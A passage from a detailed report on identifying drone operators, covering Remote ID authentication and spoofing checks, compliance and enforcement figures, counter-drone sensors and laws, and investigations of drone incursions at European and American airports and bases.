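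Signatures are demanding for small drones. They are long compared with a Bluetooth message, and they take time to compute. The TBRD experiment tried a lighter method, TESLA, which Europe's Galileo navigation satellites already use. It replaces signatures with keys that the drone reveals after a delay:

1. Before take-off, the pilot's phone picks a random final key, Kₙ, and works backwards with a one-way function F, so that Kₙ₋₁ = F(Kₙ) and so on down to K₀. Anyone who has K₃ can compute K₂, but not K₄.
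2. The phone sends K₀ to a trusted server, with the identifier and the planned length of the flight, and loads the other keys onto the drone.
3. In each time interval, the drone attaches to its message a short code computed from the message and a key derived from that interval's secret key. It also reveals the key from an earlier interval.
4. A receiver stores the message, waits for its key to arrive, recomputes the code, and checks that the key leads back to the K₀ on the server.

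A forger can't use a key the drone has revealed, because receivers reject messages that arrive after their key is public. In the prototype, this method cut the time to authenticate a message from 1.2 seconds with a digital signature to 10 milliseconds, and halved the extra data. The rule requires a message every second, so a drone that took 1.2 seconds to sign each one would fall behind. DRIP can also ease this problem by letting one signature cover several messages.

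The delayed keys make recorded messages weaker evidence for investigators. Once a key is public, anyone can use it to make a message that looks genuine, so a recording is convincing only to someone who trusts the receiver's owner to have logged the true time of arrival. With an ordinary signature, a court could check the message years later without relying on the owner. TESLA suits a drone that needs to know immediately whether a neighbour's position is real, but a signature seems better for evidence.

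### False positions

Authentication shows which key produced a message, and the holder of a valid key can still lie about where the drone is. Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues (2026), in *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power*, test the claimed position against something the drone cannot so easily control, the strength of its signal at several receivers. They model the power that a receiver measures as

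r = β − 10γ log₁₀(d) + noise,

where d is the distance to the drone, β depends mainly on how powerfully it transmits, and γ is the rate at which the signal fades. The receivers don't know β or γ, because Remote ID messages do not state the transmit power and surroundings vary.

They can still check whether the claim is consistent. Receivers around a stadium, for example, can plot the power they measure against the logarithm of their distance from the claimed position. If the claim is true, the points scatter around a straight line, whatever the values of β and γ, but if it is false, they usually depart from any line by more than noise would explain. Whoever runs the receivers can fix the test's false-positive rate exactly in advance, for any layout and any number of messages, whereas earlier methods needed a new simulation for each site. The test needs at least four receivers if the drone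 is hovering. In simulations where both methods had to keep false alarms rare, it did considerably better than estimating the drone's position and comparing that with the claim.

Dickerson and colleagues prove that bigger lies about a drone's location are not always easier to catch. When a drone claims to be extremely far away, its claimed distances from all the receivers are nearly equal. A different transmit power could explain the part they have in common, and a different fading rate could explain much of the remaining variation. In some directions, a large enough lie can therefore stay undetectable at the chosen error rates. Longer observation and better-placed receivers reduce the problem, and so would reliable knowledge of each drone model's transmit power. Dickerson and colleagues also assume that the attacker transmits at constant power and in all directions, but a capable attacker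 might do neither.

*Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Webb, Bjorkman et al., 2026) also estimates the true location of a drone that broadcasts a false position. The method needs at least four receivers because it must solve for the drone's three coordinates and its transmit power. In a simulation of package deliveries, the other drones acted as the receivers. They steered around the area where the spoofing drone was likely to be, and had fewer near-collisions than drones that treated every broadcast position as accurate. The study assumed that identifiers were authentic, so it did not address drones that falsify both their identifier and their position.

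All of these checks concern the drone, but investigators looking for a person care more about the position of the control station. Signal strength cannot confirm that position, because the aircraft sends the message. A pilot with modified equipment could report a false control station position and keep everything else accurate. To detect this, the police would have to send someone to look, or else locate the controller's own radio signal.

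### How many drones comply

A pilot who wants to stay anonymous doesn't need to forge anything, because turning the broadcast off is easier. The available figures don't measure what share of drones in the air are broadcasting.

The Remote ID rollout started slowly. Manufacturers had to build it into new drones from September 2022, and pilots had to use it from 16 September 2023. A few days before the pilots' deadline, the FAA announced that it might not act against those who failed to comply before 16 March 2024. Add-on modules were scarce, and the agency had a backlog of applications for exempt flying sites. ASSURE worried that the delay would encourage pilots to put off buying equipment, since those who did faced no penalty.

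In April 2025, more than a year after that grace period ended, only 50% of the 415,095 registrations under Part 107 (the rules for commercial and other non-recreational flying) and 31% of recreational registrations listed Remote ID equipment. These figures count only what owners entered in a form. Some of the drones without listed equipment may be broadcasting anyway, while others may be broken, unused or too light to need it. But missing entries directly affect attribution, because a serial number that isn't in the registry won't lead to an owner, even if a receiver picks it up clearly.

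The law firm Rupprecht Law searched the registry for aircraft made by DJI, Talos, EA Vision and XAG and found that 4,612, or 62%, appeared non-compliant. That implies a total of about 7,500, far too few to include DJI's consumer drones. The count probably covers large agricultural models, since the other three companies are known for crop-spraying drones. The firm also found that owners whose drones lacked approved built-in equipment had rarely added a module, and it suspects that many do not know they need one.

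Manufacturers caused some of the failures. SkySafe, a company that sells drone detection, graded the main brands shortly before full enforcement (ASDNews, 2024). Skydio was fully ready, partly because its app did not let users switch the broadcast off. DJI had minor issues and Autel major flaws, while SwellPro, EXO and Yuneec were not compliant. In a month of data from its own sensors, SkySafe found that 43% of the Parrot drones broadcasting Remote ID used an identifier in an older French format that did not meet the American standard. SkySafe has a commercial interest in showing that Remote ID has gaps, but the Parrot finding is specific enough for another company with sensors to check. *Field Evaluation of Remote Identification Broadcast Performance* tested several commercial add-on modules in flight and found that their performance differed from the manufacturers' specifications.

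The largest set of observations comes from ASSURE's follow-on study, which had 166 sensors at 64 locations by late 2025. DJI made more than 96% of the drones detected, while DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, puts DJI's share of sales at between 76% and 90%. Other makes may be less likely to broadcast, and DJI owners may also fly more often or nearer to the sensors. DroneXL notes that the data exclude drones without Remote ID, including home-built aircraft and many of the racing-style drones that pilots fly through video goggles. To measure compliance properly, researchers would have to detect drones at the same places by other means, such as radar, and count how many were not broadcasting.

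### What enforcement there has been

Remote ID data show that many pilots who broadcast appear to break other rules. The earlier ASSURE study had altitude data for 6,037 flights. Embry-Riddle, the university that led the study, reported that at least 1,354 of them (22%) reached 400 feet, the usual legal ceiling, or higher. In the follow-on study, 58% of flights in the controlled airspace that the FAA has mapped around airports went above the altitude marked for their location. Some of these pilots had permission, and the researchers could not tell which, but it seems unlikely that most did. A pilot who feared identification would presumably stay low or switch the signal off.

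The study's lead researcher, Ryan Wallace, thinks the policy is "bearing fruit" because it shows the FAA where the risky areas are. That is a fair claim, but it doesn't mean that the policy identifies offenders. Remote ID data can also help reconstruct an accident. For example, ASSURE's sensors recorded the path and altitude of a drone that hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis.

Flying's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect* reported in March 2024 that pilots who broke the rule now risked fines or the loss of their licences. There seems to be no public count of fines or prosecutions for failing to broadcast Remote ID, or for other offences that the signal exposed. Such cases would be hard to count, partly because an official account that mentions "drone detection equipment" may mean either Remote ID or DroneID, a separate identification signal that DJI's drones were sending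 before the federal rule existed. Also, when an officer uses the broadcast to find a pilot, the case then rests on what the officer saw, and the signal may not appear in the file.

Remote ID may therefore have led the police to someone, even though there are no recorded cases. But there were probably few such cases, because through 2024 the local police whom GAO interviewed hardly knew about it and had to wait two days for a name.

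### The pilots' objection

Some pilots think Remote ID reveals too much about them. Tyler Brennan, a drone user who owned the racing-drone shop RaceDayQuads, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the rule in *Brennan v. Dickson*. His main argument was that making every drone report its pilot's location amounted to constant government surveillance without a warrant, which the Fourth Amendment forbids.

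The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit rejected the challenge in July 2022. Fourth Amendment protection generally depends on whether a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the court found that people flying drones in the open air generally have none in the location of the drone or its controls during flight. Like the FAA, the court relied on a comparison with number plates, because the public can read the signal but only officials can look up the name and address registered to it. The court also rejected Brennan's complaints about the FAA's procedure.

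Brennan challenged the whole rule before pilots had to comply with it, which made the case hard to win. The court left room for later challenges to particular uses of Remote ID. A pilot might have a stronger claim if the government stored years of broadcasts and searched them to reconstruct one person's movements, or used them to watch someone's home. The rule itself did not provide for that kind of storage, which helped the FAA's case.

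Many pilots worry more about strangers than about the government. A pilot alone in a field broadcasts a location accurate to within 100 feet, and anyone nearby with a phone can read it, including a thief who wants the drone or a neighbour who is angry about it. Keeping the registry private doesn't prevent this, because someone can find and confront the pilot without knowing their name. The court's answer does not really meet this objection, since it addresses whether the design is constitutional, not whether it is wise. The FAA could have restricted the control-station position to the police, for example by encrypting it, but local officers would then have needed receivers with the right keys, and GAO's findings suggest that they would have waited a long time for them.

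Bulk collection has also become more practical since the ruling. The ASSURE researchers tracked individual drones from month to month by serial number, without needing the owners' names, and recorded where the pilots stood. A company with enough receivers could do the same, and could soon identify a pilot who always takes off from the same garden. A session ID that changed with every flight would make this much harder while still letting the FAA find the owner. It would not help a pilot who fears being approached by a stranger while flying, because the message would still include the pilot's position.

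## Detecting drones that do not identify themselves

When a pilot switches off Remote ID, radar, cameras, microphones and radio-frequency receivers may still reveal the drone. Counter-UAS work (detecting, identifying and stopping unmanned aircraft) relies on these four kinds of sensor. The receivers pick up the signals that a drone and its controller usually exchange. They are the only sensors that regularly show where the operator is, and they can do so only while the operator is transmitting.

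### Radar

A radar transmits radio waves and measures the echoes. An echo's delay gives the object's distance, and its change in frequency, the Doppler shift, gives the object's speed towards or away from the radar. The strength of the echo depends on the object's radar cross-section, the area of an idealised reflector that would return the same echo. A common working figure for a small drone is 0.01 square metres, the area of a square 10 centimetres across.

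Distance weakens the echo on both legs of the journey. The outgoing wave spreads over an area that grows with the square of the distance R, so the power that reaches the drone falls as 1/R², and the echo spreads in the same way on its return. The power the radar receives is therefore proportional to

σ / R⁴,

where σ is the radar cross-section. If the radar needs a certain minimum echo, its maximum range varies with the fourth root of σ. Suppose it can detect a target of 1 square metre at 20 km. For the small drone, the range is

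20 km × (0.01)^¼ ≈ 20 km × 0.316 ≈ 6.3 km.

A small drone detected at 6.3 km and flying straight at the radar at 15 metres per second gives the people on the ground about seven minutes' warning. A larger target, detected at 20 km, would give them about 22 minutes at the same speed. The radar would need to transmit 100 times the power to detect the small drone at 20 km.

Real ranges are often shorter, since the calculation assumes a clear view and no competing echoes. Small drones fly low, and *EchoHawk* (2026), a study of acoustic detection, notes that radar then has to separate them from ground echoes, called clutter. Many radars do this by discarding echoes with little or no Doppler shift. The echo from a hovering drone's body also has almost no Doppler shift, so the same filter can remove it. That may explain why some systems lost a drone when it stopped moving, an early result that the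 FAA described to airports in a 2018 letter (Insurance Journal, 2018).

Engineers can make the filter less strict, but the radar then reports more birds, which are similar to drones in size and speed. Some radars also look for the extra Doppler shifts that spinning rotor blades produce, but the blades return a weaker echo than the body, so the radar can detect them only at closer range. Crewed aircraft are easier to rule out because most carry transponders, and the system can compare its tracks with their reported positions.

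A radar track shows where the aircraft went, and sometimes where it took off or landed, but the radar cannot detect the pilot directly. A drone with 30 minutes of battery at 15 metres per second could start 13.5 km away and still get home, well beyond the 6.3 km at which this radar would first detect it. A circle with a 13.5 km radius covers about 570 square kilometres. The track narrows the search to a direction, and police who can follow the drone home may find its pilot there.

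### Radio receivers

A pilot's commands usually travel at 2.4 or 5.8 GHz, and the drone often sends its video and flight data back on the same bands, according to Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management*. A receiver can pick up both signals without transmitting anything. Its range is typically a few kilometres, but less in a city. A controller at ground level behind a row of houses is harder to pick up than a drone above the roofs, so a receiver may find the aircraft but miss the pilot.

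*Section 383 Update and UAS Detection System Process* (Lyons and Patterson, 2024) lists the main methods that the FAA has tested. A library-based receiver compares what it picks up with stored descriptions of known drone signals. It can identify the make of drone but may miss a home-built radio link that is not in the library.

Direction finding measures the bearing of a signal, and two receivers in different places can locate the transmitter where their bearings cross. A bearing error of 2 degrees shifts the line by about 70 metres at a distance of 2 km. That is accurate enough to send an officer to the right car park but not to pick one person out of a crowd.

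Receivers can also compare arrival times. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if a signal reaches receiver A one microsecond before receiver B, the transmitter is 300 metres closer to A than to B. That places the transmitter on a curve, and a third receiver gives a second curve that crosses the first at the transmitter's position. The receivers' clocks have to agree closely, because a disagreement of a tenth of a microsecond changes the calculated distance difference by 30 metres.

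When a system applies these methods to the controller's signal, it locates the person holding the controller. Flying's *FAA Reveals UAS Detection Program* reported that a prototype the FAA evaluated at Atlantic City's airport in 2016 was designed to find both the drone and its operator this way. Like the control-station position in a Remote ID message, the result gives the operator's location but not their name. It is harder to falsify than the Remote ID position because the receivers measure where the signal comes from and don't rely on what the message contains.

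Radio receivers can miss drones and can also report drones that are not there. The FAA warned in a 2018 letter that heavy radio traffic around airports made control signals harder to detect than expected, and in some cases impossible. *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026) tested whether a detector would report a linked drone when only a controller was switched on, an error that most earlier studies had not examined separately. The researchers trained the detector to distinguish ordinary background radio from a controller linked to a drone, and it did so with a balanced accuracy of 0.992, the average of its success rates in the two situations. They then gave it 60 scans of a controller with no drone, and it reported a linked drone in 30. A hobbyist updating a controller's software in a hotel near an airport could cause the same false alarm, and the system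 might direct police to the room. The study proposes letting the detector defer a decision when the evidence is unclear.

Investigators cannot trace a drone's operator by radio when the drone flies a stored route. The pilot loads a list of positions before take-off and the drone follows them by satellite navigation, so nobody needs to send it commands. If it also sends no video or flight data, receivers have nothing to pick up. Investigators then need other evidence, such as footage from a camera near the take-off point or the memory of a crashed drone. Similarly, an operator who self-hosts an AI agent leaves no session in a vendor's log.

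*Acoustic Drone Package Delivery Detection* (2026) and *DroneShield-AI* (2026) both mention encryption alongside stored routes, but encryption and stored routes affect attribution differently. Encryption hides a signal's contents, including any position the drone reports, but not the direction the signal comes from, so direction finding can still lead to the pilot. A pilot who controls the drone over a 4G or 5G network is harder to trace by radio, because the pilot's transmissions look like other phone traffic and may come from another city. The phone company's records may then be better evidence than anything a receiver near the drone could collect.

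An operator who uses a stored route gives up live video and the ability to react. Stored routes are better suited to flying over a fixed building than to following a person. Most careless pilots fly by hand, and radio detection remains useful for finding them.

### Cameras and microphones

Cameras record visible light or, in thermal models, heat. They are most useful for checking what a radar has detected, and the footage may show a package hanging under the drone. Their main limitation is that distant drones look small. In a camera with 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, a 30-centimetre drone 1 km away is roughly one pixel wide. Zooming in to a 3-degree view makes it about 23 pixels wide, but the camera then needs another sensor to direct it.

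*EventRadar* (2026) uses an event camera, whose pixels record only changes in brightness, so a moving object stands out from a still background. Its outdoor recordings cover drones 700 metres to 1.5 km away, in varied light and with distracting objects in view. The researchers scored both unwanted detections and missed drones, since either can mislead responders.

Birds are a persistent problem for cameras used to detect drones. The survey *Securing the Skies* (2025) lists, among earlier work, a detector with an average precision of 0.970 on one collection of drone videos and 0.498 on another, Drone-vs-Bird. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the drones with fewer false detections. The collections differ in more than the number of birds, so birds may not explain the whole gap, but a buyer who saw only the higher score would greatly overestimate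 how well the detector works on footage like Drone-vs-Bird.

Microphones pick up the sound of the propellers, which is strongest at multiples of the rate at which blades pass a fixed point. A two-bladed propeller turning 100 times a second produces a tone at 200 Hz. *DroneShield-AI* cites earlier work that detected drones at up to 80 metres, a distance a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers in just over five seconds. Wind and city noise also interfere. The paper's review of earlier work gives false-positive rates of 8–15% in realistic settings, and its own system had a false-alarm rate of 14.7% in urban conditions.

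False alarm rates this high are a practical problem. A microphone system that made one decision a minute and wrongly flagged 8% of the minutes without a drone would raise about 115 false alarms a day. After checking dozens of these, guards would probably respond more slowly to new alarms.

Some acoustic studies also report better results than a buyer would get. *EchoHawk* includes a study of leakage between recording sessions. If clips from the same session appear in both the training and test data, a detector can score well by recognising that day's background noise. On one data set in *Securing the Skies*, a microphone detector scored about 0.93 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed drones and false detections, while a visible-light camera scored 0.69–0.86, but the microphone might not do better at a windy airport.

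Unlike radio receivers, microphones can detect a drone that flies a stored route without transmitting, because it still makes noise. They may also provide evidence of what the drone did. *Acoustic Drone Package Delivery Detection* estimates the rate at which the blades pass and uses it to predict when a drone has delivered a package, which could help a prison decide where to search. But neither microphones nor cameras locate the operator, unless the operator appears in the footage.

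### What field trials have found

Buyers of drone detection systems have had little independent evidence of how well they work. *An Objective-Driven Test Method for Comparative Performance Evaluation of Commercial DTI Solutions* (Mohamoud, van de Pol and colleagues, 2024) reported that evidence did not support sellers' claims about their systems and that no standard test existed. It proposed one and described its use in two operational trials. The buyer chooses realistic scenarios, measures each system on the same flights, and combines the results into a weighted score. A prison that wants to catch pilots could give most weight to locating the operator, while an airport might care more about false alarms, so the two could rank the same systems differently.

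The FAA has run the largest programme described here, but has published few results from it. Lyons and Patterson report 14,772 flights at five airports, with 42 drones, 13 flight locations and five flight patterns. Of the 21 detection technologies, 62% completed the programme. Companies that dropped out during testing did so mainly because of radio problems and poor performance. The presentation gives no detection or false-alarm rates. According to the 2018 letter, systems in the FAA's earlier tests produced so many false alarms that airports would have needed many people to monitor them.

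Later tests away from airports sound more encouraging. Over two weeks in April 2025, ASSURE flew more than 100 commercial and home-built drones at Cape May, New Jersey. The equipment detected and identified all of them, according to an FAA video described in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Regulation and Technology Changes Needed for Drone Detection, Mitigation in US Airspace*. This result is hard to interpret without a count of false alarms, because a sensor that raised the alarm constantly would also detect every drone. The FAA moved the tests to the heat of New Mexico in June 2025, and in July 2026 its staff observed further trials run by the Transportation Security Administration at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, according to the FAA's *TSA cUAS Testing Support* (2026).

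INTERPOL (2022) describes a three-day exercise with the Norwegian police at Oslo's main airport, which stayed open throughout. INTERPOL considered it the first to test a wide range of counter-drone systems at a working airport, where there is real air traffic and radio congestion that a test range lacks. The evaluators graded the systems on finding pilots as well as drones.

The most useful figures for attribution come from three Super Bowls, where the FBI and FAA recorded drones in temporary no-fly areas. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety Enforcement* (2024) describes these cases from detection to legal action.

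| | Atlanta, 2019 | Miami, 2020 | Tampa, 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones detected | 47 | 96 | 93 | 236 |
| FAA investigations | 21 | 82 | 41 | 144 |
| FAA legal enforcement actions | 21 | 38 | 25 | 84 |
| People criminally charged | None reported | 3 | 2 | 5 |

There were 84 enforcement actions for 236 detections, or about 36%. The true share of pilots caught could be higher, because some pilots may have flown more than once. But the FAA warns that most detection systems depend on known radio signals and may have little or no effect against a drone that sends none, so the count may leave out the drones that are hardest to detect. At Tampa, the FBI seized a drone whose operator it had not identified. The FAA found it difficult to locate pilots in real time even under unusually favourable conditions, with federal teams waiting at a known place on known dates.

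### Who may intercept signals or stop a drone

American law restricts radio receivers, the best sensors for finding an operator, more than it restricts radar, cameras and microphones. The Wiretap Act limits the interception of communications, and the Pen/Trap Statute limits the collection of data about them, such as where they come from. *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that both may apply when police intercept a drone's signals. The FAA says those other sensors may not raise the same problems. Stopping a drone involves further laws. Jamming may be illegal interference, taking over the controls may be computer crime, and shooting the drone down may count as destroying an aircraft.

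Until December 2025, only the Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Energy had express exemptions. Local officers could take part if the FBI deputised them, but they worked under federal authority, according to HSToday's *New Federal Counter-Drone Rule Gives Local Police and Corrections Agencies Authority*. In 2020, federal agencies warned those without exemptions that using detection equipment could break surveillance laws. Tracking a drone by radar was therefore less legally risky for a town's police than intercepting the signal that might lead to its pilot.

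The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on 18 December 2025, extended this authority to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies. It also let the Justice and Homeland Security departments act more widely to enforce the law, where their powers had previously centred on protecting particular facilities. The rule that puts the local powers into effect began on 1 July 2026 and has two levels:

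- Detection and warning covers identifying and tracking a drone and warning its operator. Officers qualify through a free online course.
- Mitigation covers disrupting, seizing or destroying a drone. Most officers need a two-week residential course at an FBI centre in Alabama.

The centre had trained 61 officers from 46 of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies by the day the rule took effect. The detection course should spread much faster, and it matters more for attribution because an officer can find a drone's pilot without bringing the drone down.

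The rule's safeguards suit planned events better than unexpected drone flights. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that an agency must give 30 days' notice of a mitigation operation, submit its plan a week ahead, and tell air traffic control within five minutes of switching the equipment on. Prisons and similar sites can get standing approval for up to a year. Agencies must also delete intercepted communications within 180 days unless an exception applies, such as a continuing criminal investigation, so the evidence may be gone if a victim complains seven months later. The new local powers expire at the end of 2031.

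The use of jamming against drones remains in dispute. On 2 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allowed qualifying agencies to use approved transmitting equipment for 180 days, and ruled that they could jam drones without breaking the ban on radio interference. A month later, CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the FCC to reconsider. It argued that Congress had not exempted local agencies from the ban, and that the FCC should start with a closely monitored pilot programme, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). Jamming can help or hinder attribution. Sharifi and colleagues note that a drone that loses its control link may land, hover or fly back to its starting point. Police could follow a returning drone to its pilot, but the jamming might also drown out the controller's signal.

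Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Department of Transportation announced a shared federal process for evaluating and deploying counter-drone equipment. The new authority does not cover private owners. A stadium company or a homeowner can read Remote ID broadcasts but could break the law by intercepting a pilot's control link.

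British law restricts interception in a similar way. The Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 makes it an offence to use radio equipment, without authority, to learn the contents or sender of a message meant for someone else. The Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021 gave police powers to order a person to land a drone and, in some circumstances, to stop and search people for one. Officers can use either power only on a suspect they have already found.

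## Drone incursions with unknown operators, and cases that were solved

Reports of drones repeatedly closed Gatwick, one of London's main airports, over three days in December 2018. Sussex Police never found out who was responsible. Police in North America and Europe have since had the same trouble identifying drone operators. When they have succeeded, it was usually because they had the drone or reached the pilot during the flight.

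### Gatwick, Langley and New Jersey

The police wrongly arrested Paul and Elaine Gait over the Gatwick drone sightings. Armed officers stormed their home and held the couple for 36 hours before releasing them without charge. The Independent's *Gatwick Airport drone arrest couple to receive £200,000 police payout* reports that the Gaits owned no drones and had been at work during the sightings. A phone call to an employer could probably have confirmed that they were at work. The police later settled the couple's claims for wrongful arrest and false imprisonment, and apologised. According to The National, the couple received £55,000 in compensation and £145,000 for legal costs.

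The investigation had 96 people of interest, according to an independent review reported by DroneDJ. Without a captured drone, detectives had little evidence to show which of them, if any, was guilty. The police have also said that some sightings may have been of their own drones, according to the Jersey Evening Post.

Unknown aircraft appeared at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia over 17 days in December 2023. The Pentagon confirmed the incursions ten months later, and WHRO's *The Pentagon confirmed a swarm of drones violated Langley airspace* (2024) reported that the military was still trying to work out who had controlled the drones. According to Task & Purpose, the FBI, the Defense Department and the Pentagon's office for unidentified objects had held two weeks of meetings without finding the drones' source.

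The public descriptions come mostly from eyewitnesses. General Mark Kelly of the Air Force estimated that the first drone was 20 feet (6 metres) long and flew at more than 100 miles per hour, at 3,000 to 4,000 feet, and said that a dozen more followed, according to a Jerusalem Post account taken from the Wall Street Journal. Few hobby drones could do that. For *Witness Statements Reveal Alarming 'Drone' Incursions Over Langley Air Force Base*, Warfel and Sharp (2024) obtained 22 statements from the base's guards under freedom of information law. The guards described fast-moving objects with flashing red, green and white lights, the same colours as the lights on ordinary aircraft. One guard's anti-drone device failed to register an object, which may have been a drone that sent no signal the device could recognise, or may not have been a drone.

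Langley remains the most puzzling American case because the incursions lasted long enough for a well-funded military to bring in better equipment. The Pentagon seems not to have published any radar or radio data that would let outsiders check the estimates of the drones' size and speed.

Members of the public reported most of the New Jersey sightings of late 2024. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips in a few weeks, of which about 100 deserved further investigation, according to a joint statement by four federal bodies that AAAE (2024), an association of airport executives, reprinted. The agencies concluded that people had seen lawful commercial, hobby and police drones, as well as aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. The FAA still banned drones temporarily over parts of the state, as ABC News' *FAA temporarily bans drones in parts of New Jersey* reported. In January 2025 the White House said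 that the FAA had authorised many of the drones for research and other purposes, and that hobbyists had flown others.

The White House's explanation is plausible, but it does not match individual sightings to flights, so a resident who reported a light over a reservoir still can't find out what it was.

### Northern Europe in autumn 2025

Drones stopped flights at Copenhagen's airport for about four hours on the evening of 22 September 2025. The next day, a Danish police chief blamed "a capable operator" who wanted to demonstrate certain abilities, according to TimesLIVE's *Drones that shut Copenhagen Airport flown by ‘capable operator’, Danish police say* (2025). Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called it the most serious attack so far on Denmark's critical infrastructure.

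Nine months later the police closed the case with no suspects. Jeppesen and Rasmussen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*, that the police could neither confirm nor rule out that there had been any drones. The operator had been confidently described well before anyone had established that there was one. The police also regretted their earlier wording, according to Poulsen (2026), in *Dronerne over Københavns Lufthavn*.

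Much of the alarm began with one airport employee, who reported two large drones. *The Drone That Wasn't* (sUAS News, 2026) summarises an investigation of the report by the Danish outlet Frihedsbrevet. The employee had never seen a drone in person. Police interviewed her four times and had experts analyse a colleague's phone video. They concluded that the large moving light was a training aeroplane with permission to fly there, and that the small zigzagging light was lens flare. Later that evening, another employee reported a drone that turned out to be the police helicopter searching for the first two.

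Reports then spread to other Danish airports and to military bases. By June 2026, eight of Denmark's twelve police districts had reached conclusions, and none of those eight could say for certain that illegal drones had flown, according to B.T.'s *Medie* (2026). One district had checked radar and telephone data, surveillance video and witness statements.

The Danish armed forces reached a different conclusion about their own sites. *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (Forsvarskommandoen, 2026), a public summary by Denmark's defence command, covers nearly 200 reports from military units over two weeks. The command considers that drones were present in several cases, based on soldiers' reports and technical information. On 25 September, for instance, a vessel's crew reported four drones surrounding them, which they observed with the naked eye and thermal equipment.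 The next day, thermal equipment also confirmed drones over an air base, where jamming had no visible effect. In another case that day, personnel at an air base tried jamming and fired a shotgun, but nobody found a crashed drone.

The most disputed case happened at the Borris training area on 28 September, when soldiers fired 43 rifle shots at an object that witnesses said was 150 to 200 metres up. About 15 minutes earlier, someone had spotted an object there, and a flight-tracking service had shown a commercial aircraft at 2,800 metres. A documentary by the Danish broadcaster DR included reports that the soldiers had probably fired at a passenger airliner. The defence command considers this unlikely because its traffic data showed no relevant flight over Borris at the time of the shooting.

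Distance is very hard to judge at night. An airliner with a 34-metre wingspan, directly overhead at 2,800 metres, looks as wide as a two-metre drone at about 165 metres. Experienced soldiers under a clear sky could therefore describe what they saw accurately and still misjudge its size and height. The disagreement is difficult to settle without a measured distance or a recorded radar track.

Oslo's airport closed for several hours on the same night as Copenhagen's, but Norwegian police ended their investigation in November because they had insufficient evidence that drones had even been there, according to Reuters' *Norway police end Oslo airport drone probe, citing lack of evidence*.

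In early October, Munich's airport closed overnight. Around the same time, the Belgian defence ministry began investigating reports of 15 drones flying over its Elsenborn base and apparently on into Germany, according to Ukrinform's *15 unidentified drones spotted over Belgian military base*. A month later, drones were reported at Kleine Brogel, a Belgian air base that stores American nuclear weapons. Defence Minister Theo Francken said small drones came first to test the security services' radio frequencies, followed by larger ones meant to unsettle people. A jammer failed, and a helicopter and police vehicles chased an object without catching it. Brussels and Liège airports closed a few days later.

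By April 2026, Belgian federal prosecutors had 29 files covering about 40 incidents but no firm conclusions about where the drones had come from, according to sUAS News' *Pano Investigation* (2026), a report on an investigation by the Flemish television programme Pano. Francken had given a newspaper a video of what he took to be a large drone over Brussels airport, but it showed a police helicopter.

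The Moscow Times (2025) reports that the Dutch newspaper Trouw examined about 60 European incidents and could not verify 40 of them. Another three involved hobby or tourist drones, and 11 did not involve drones. The few remaining cases included drones that NATO aircraft had shot down or that investigators had identified from debris.

### Closures and an attack in 2026

Drone reports continued to disrupt airports in September 2026. Luxembourg's only airport suspended flights for several hours on 18 September, as Meduza's *Luxembourg’s only airport halted flights for hours after ‘unauthorized drones’ were detected* (2026) reported, and closed again three days later. Reagan National Airport in Washington briefly paused flights on 16 September after pilots of two aircraft reported a drone. Berlin's airport briefly closed its runways on 23 September. Controllers there had recorded 28 drones in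 the first half of the year, or about one a week, according to Meduza's *Drone sighting briefly closes Berlin Brandenburg Airport’s runways* (2026). At that rate, a runway closure is a routine precaution and weak evidence of an attack.

A far more serious incident occurred at Leipzig/Halle, a German cargo airport, where someone found a drone carrying explosives near a Ukrainian Antonov transport aircraft shortly before midnight on 4 August 2026. Specialists defused the drone. Two days later, guards saw two drones over a military base at Mechernich in western Germany, and local police opened an investigation (Dazio, 2026, *Mysterious drone flights continue plaguing Europe after an explosive-laden drone was found*).

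Germany's federal prosecutor took over the Leipzig case within days. Investigators reportedly found a second explosive drone later in August, and by 2 September they believed they had identified two likely perpetrators, according to The Insider's *German investigators identify Russian and Belarusian suspects in Leipzig airport drone attack* (2026). Drawing on the case files, Zoria (2026) reports in *A Russian intelligence operative and a Belarusian petty criminal* that one suspect had handled preparation and logistics, and the other had left a scrap of glove on the equipment used to fly the drone. No court has tested this evidence, but investigators of the other European sightings lacked evidence of this kind.

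### How investigators found operators

The Newport News case began a few weeks after the Langley incursions and a few miles away. In January 2024 Fengyun Shi, a Chinese graduate student, flew a drone near a Virginia shipyard that builds nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, and got it stuck in a tree. A suspicious resident called the police, who questioned Shi. Shi left without the drone, and federal agents later found photographs of naval vessels on it. Shi pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours and received six months in prison. Investigators had both the drone's photographs and a witness who could identify the person who had come looking for it.

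In January 2025 a drone hit a Canadian water-scooping aircraft that was fighting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles and punched a hole in its wing. The FBI recovered pieces of the drone and traced them to Peter Akemann, who pleaded guilty to flying it unsafely. According to the Justice Department, Akemann had launched it from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the fire and lost sight of it after about 2.5 kilometres. The repairs cost at least $65,169.

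Police solved three airport cases by finding the pilot quickly. Two days after Oslo's shutdown, they found a man in his fifties flying a drone in the airport's restricted area and seized it, according to AFP's *Norway police seize drone operated by foreigner near Oslo airport* (2025). They found another pilot near the same airport in December. At Charleroi in Belgium, air traffic control systems detected a drone in September 2026 and police caught the pilot, according to BRF's *Polizei erwischt Drohnenpiloten am Flughafen von Charleroi* (2026).

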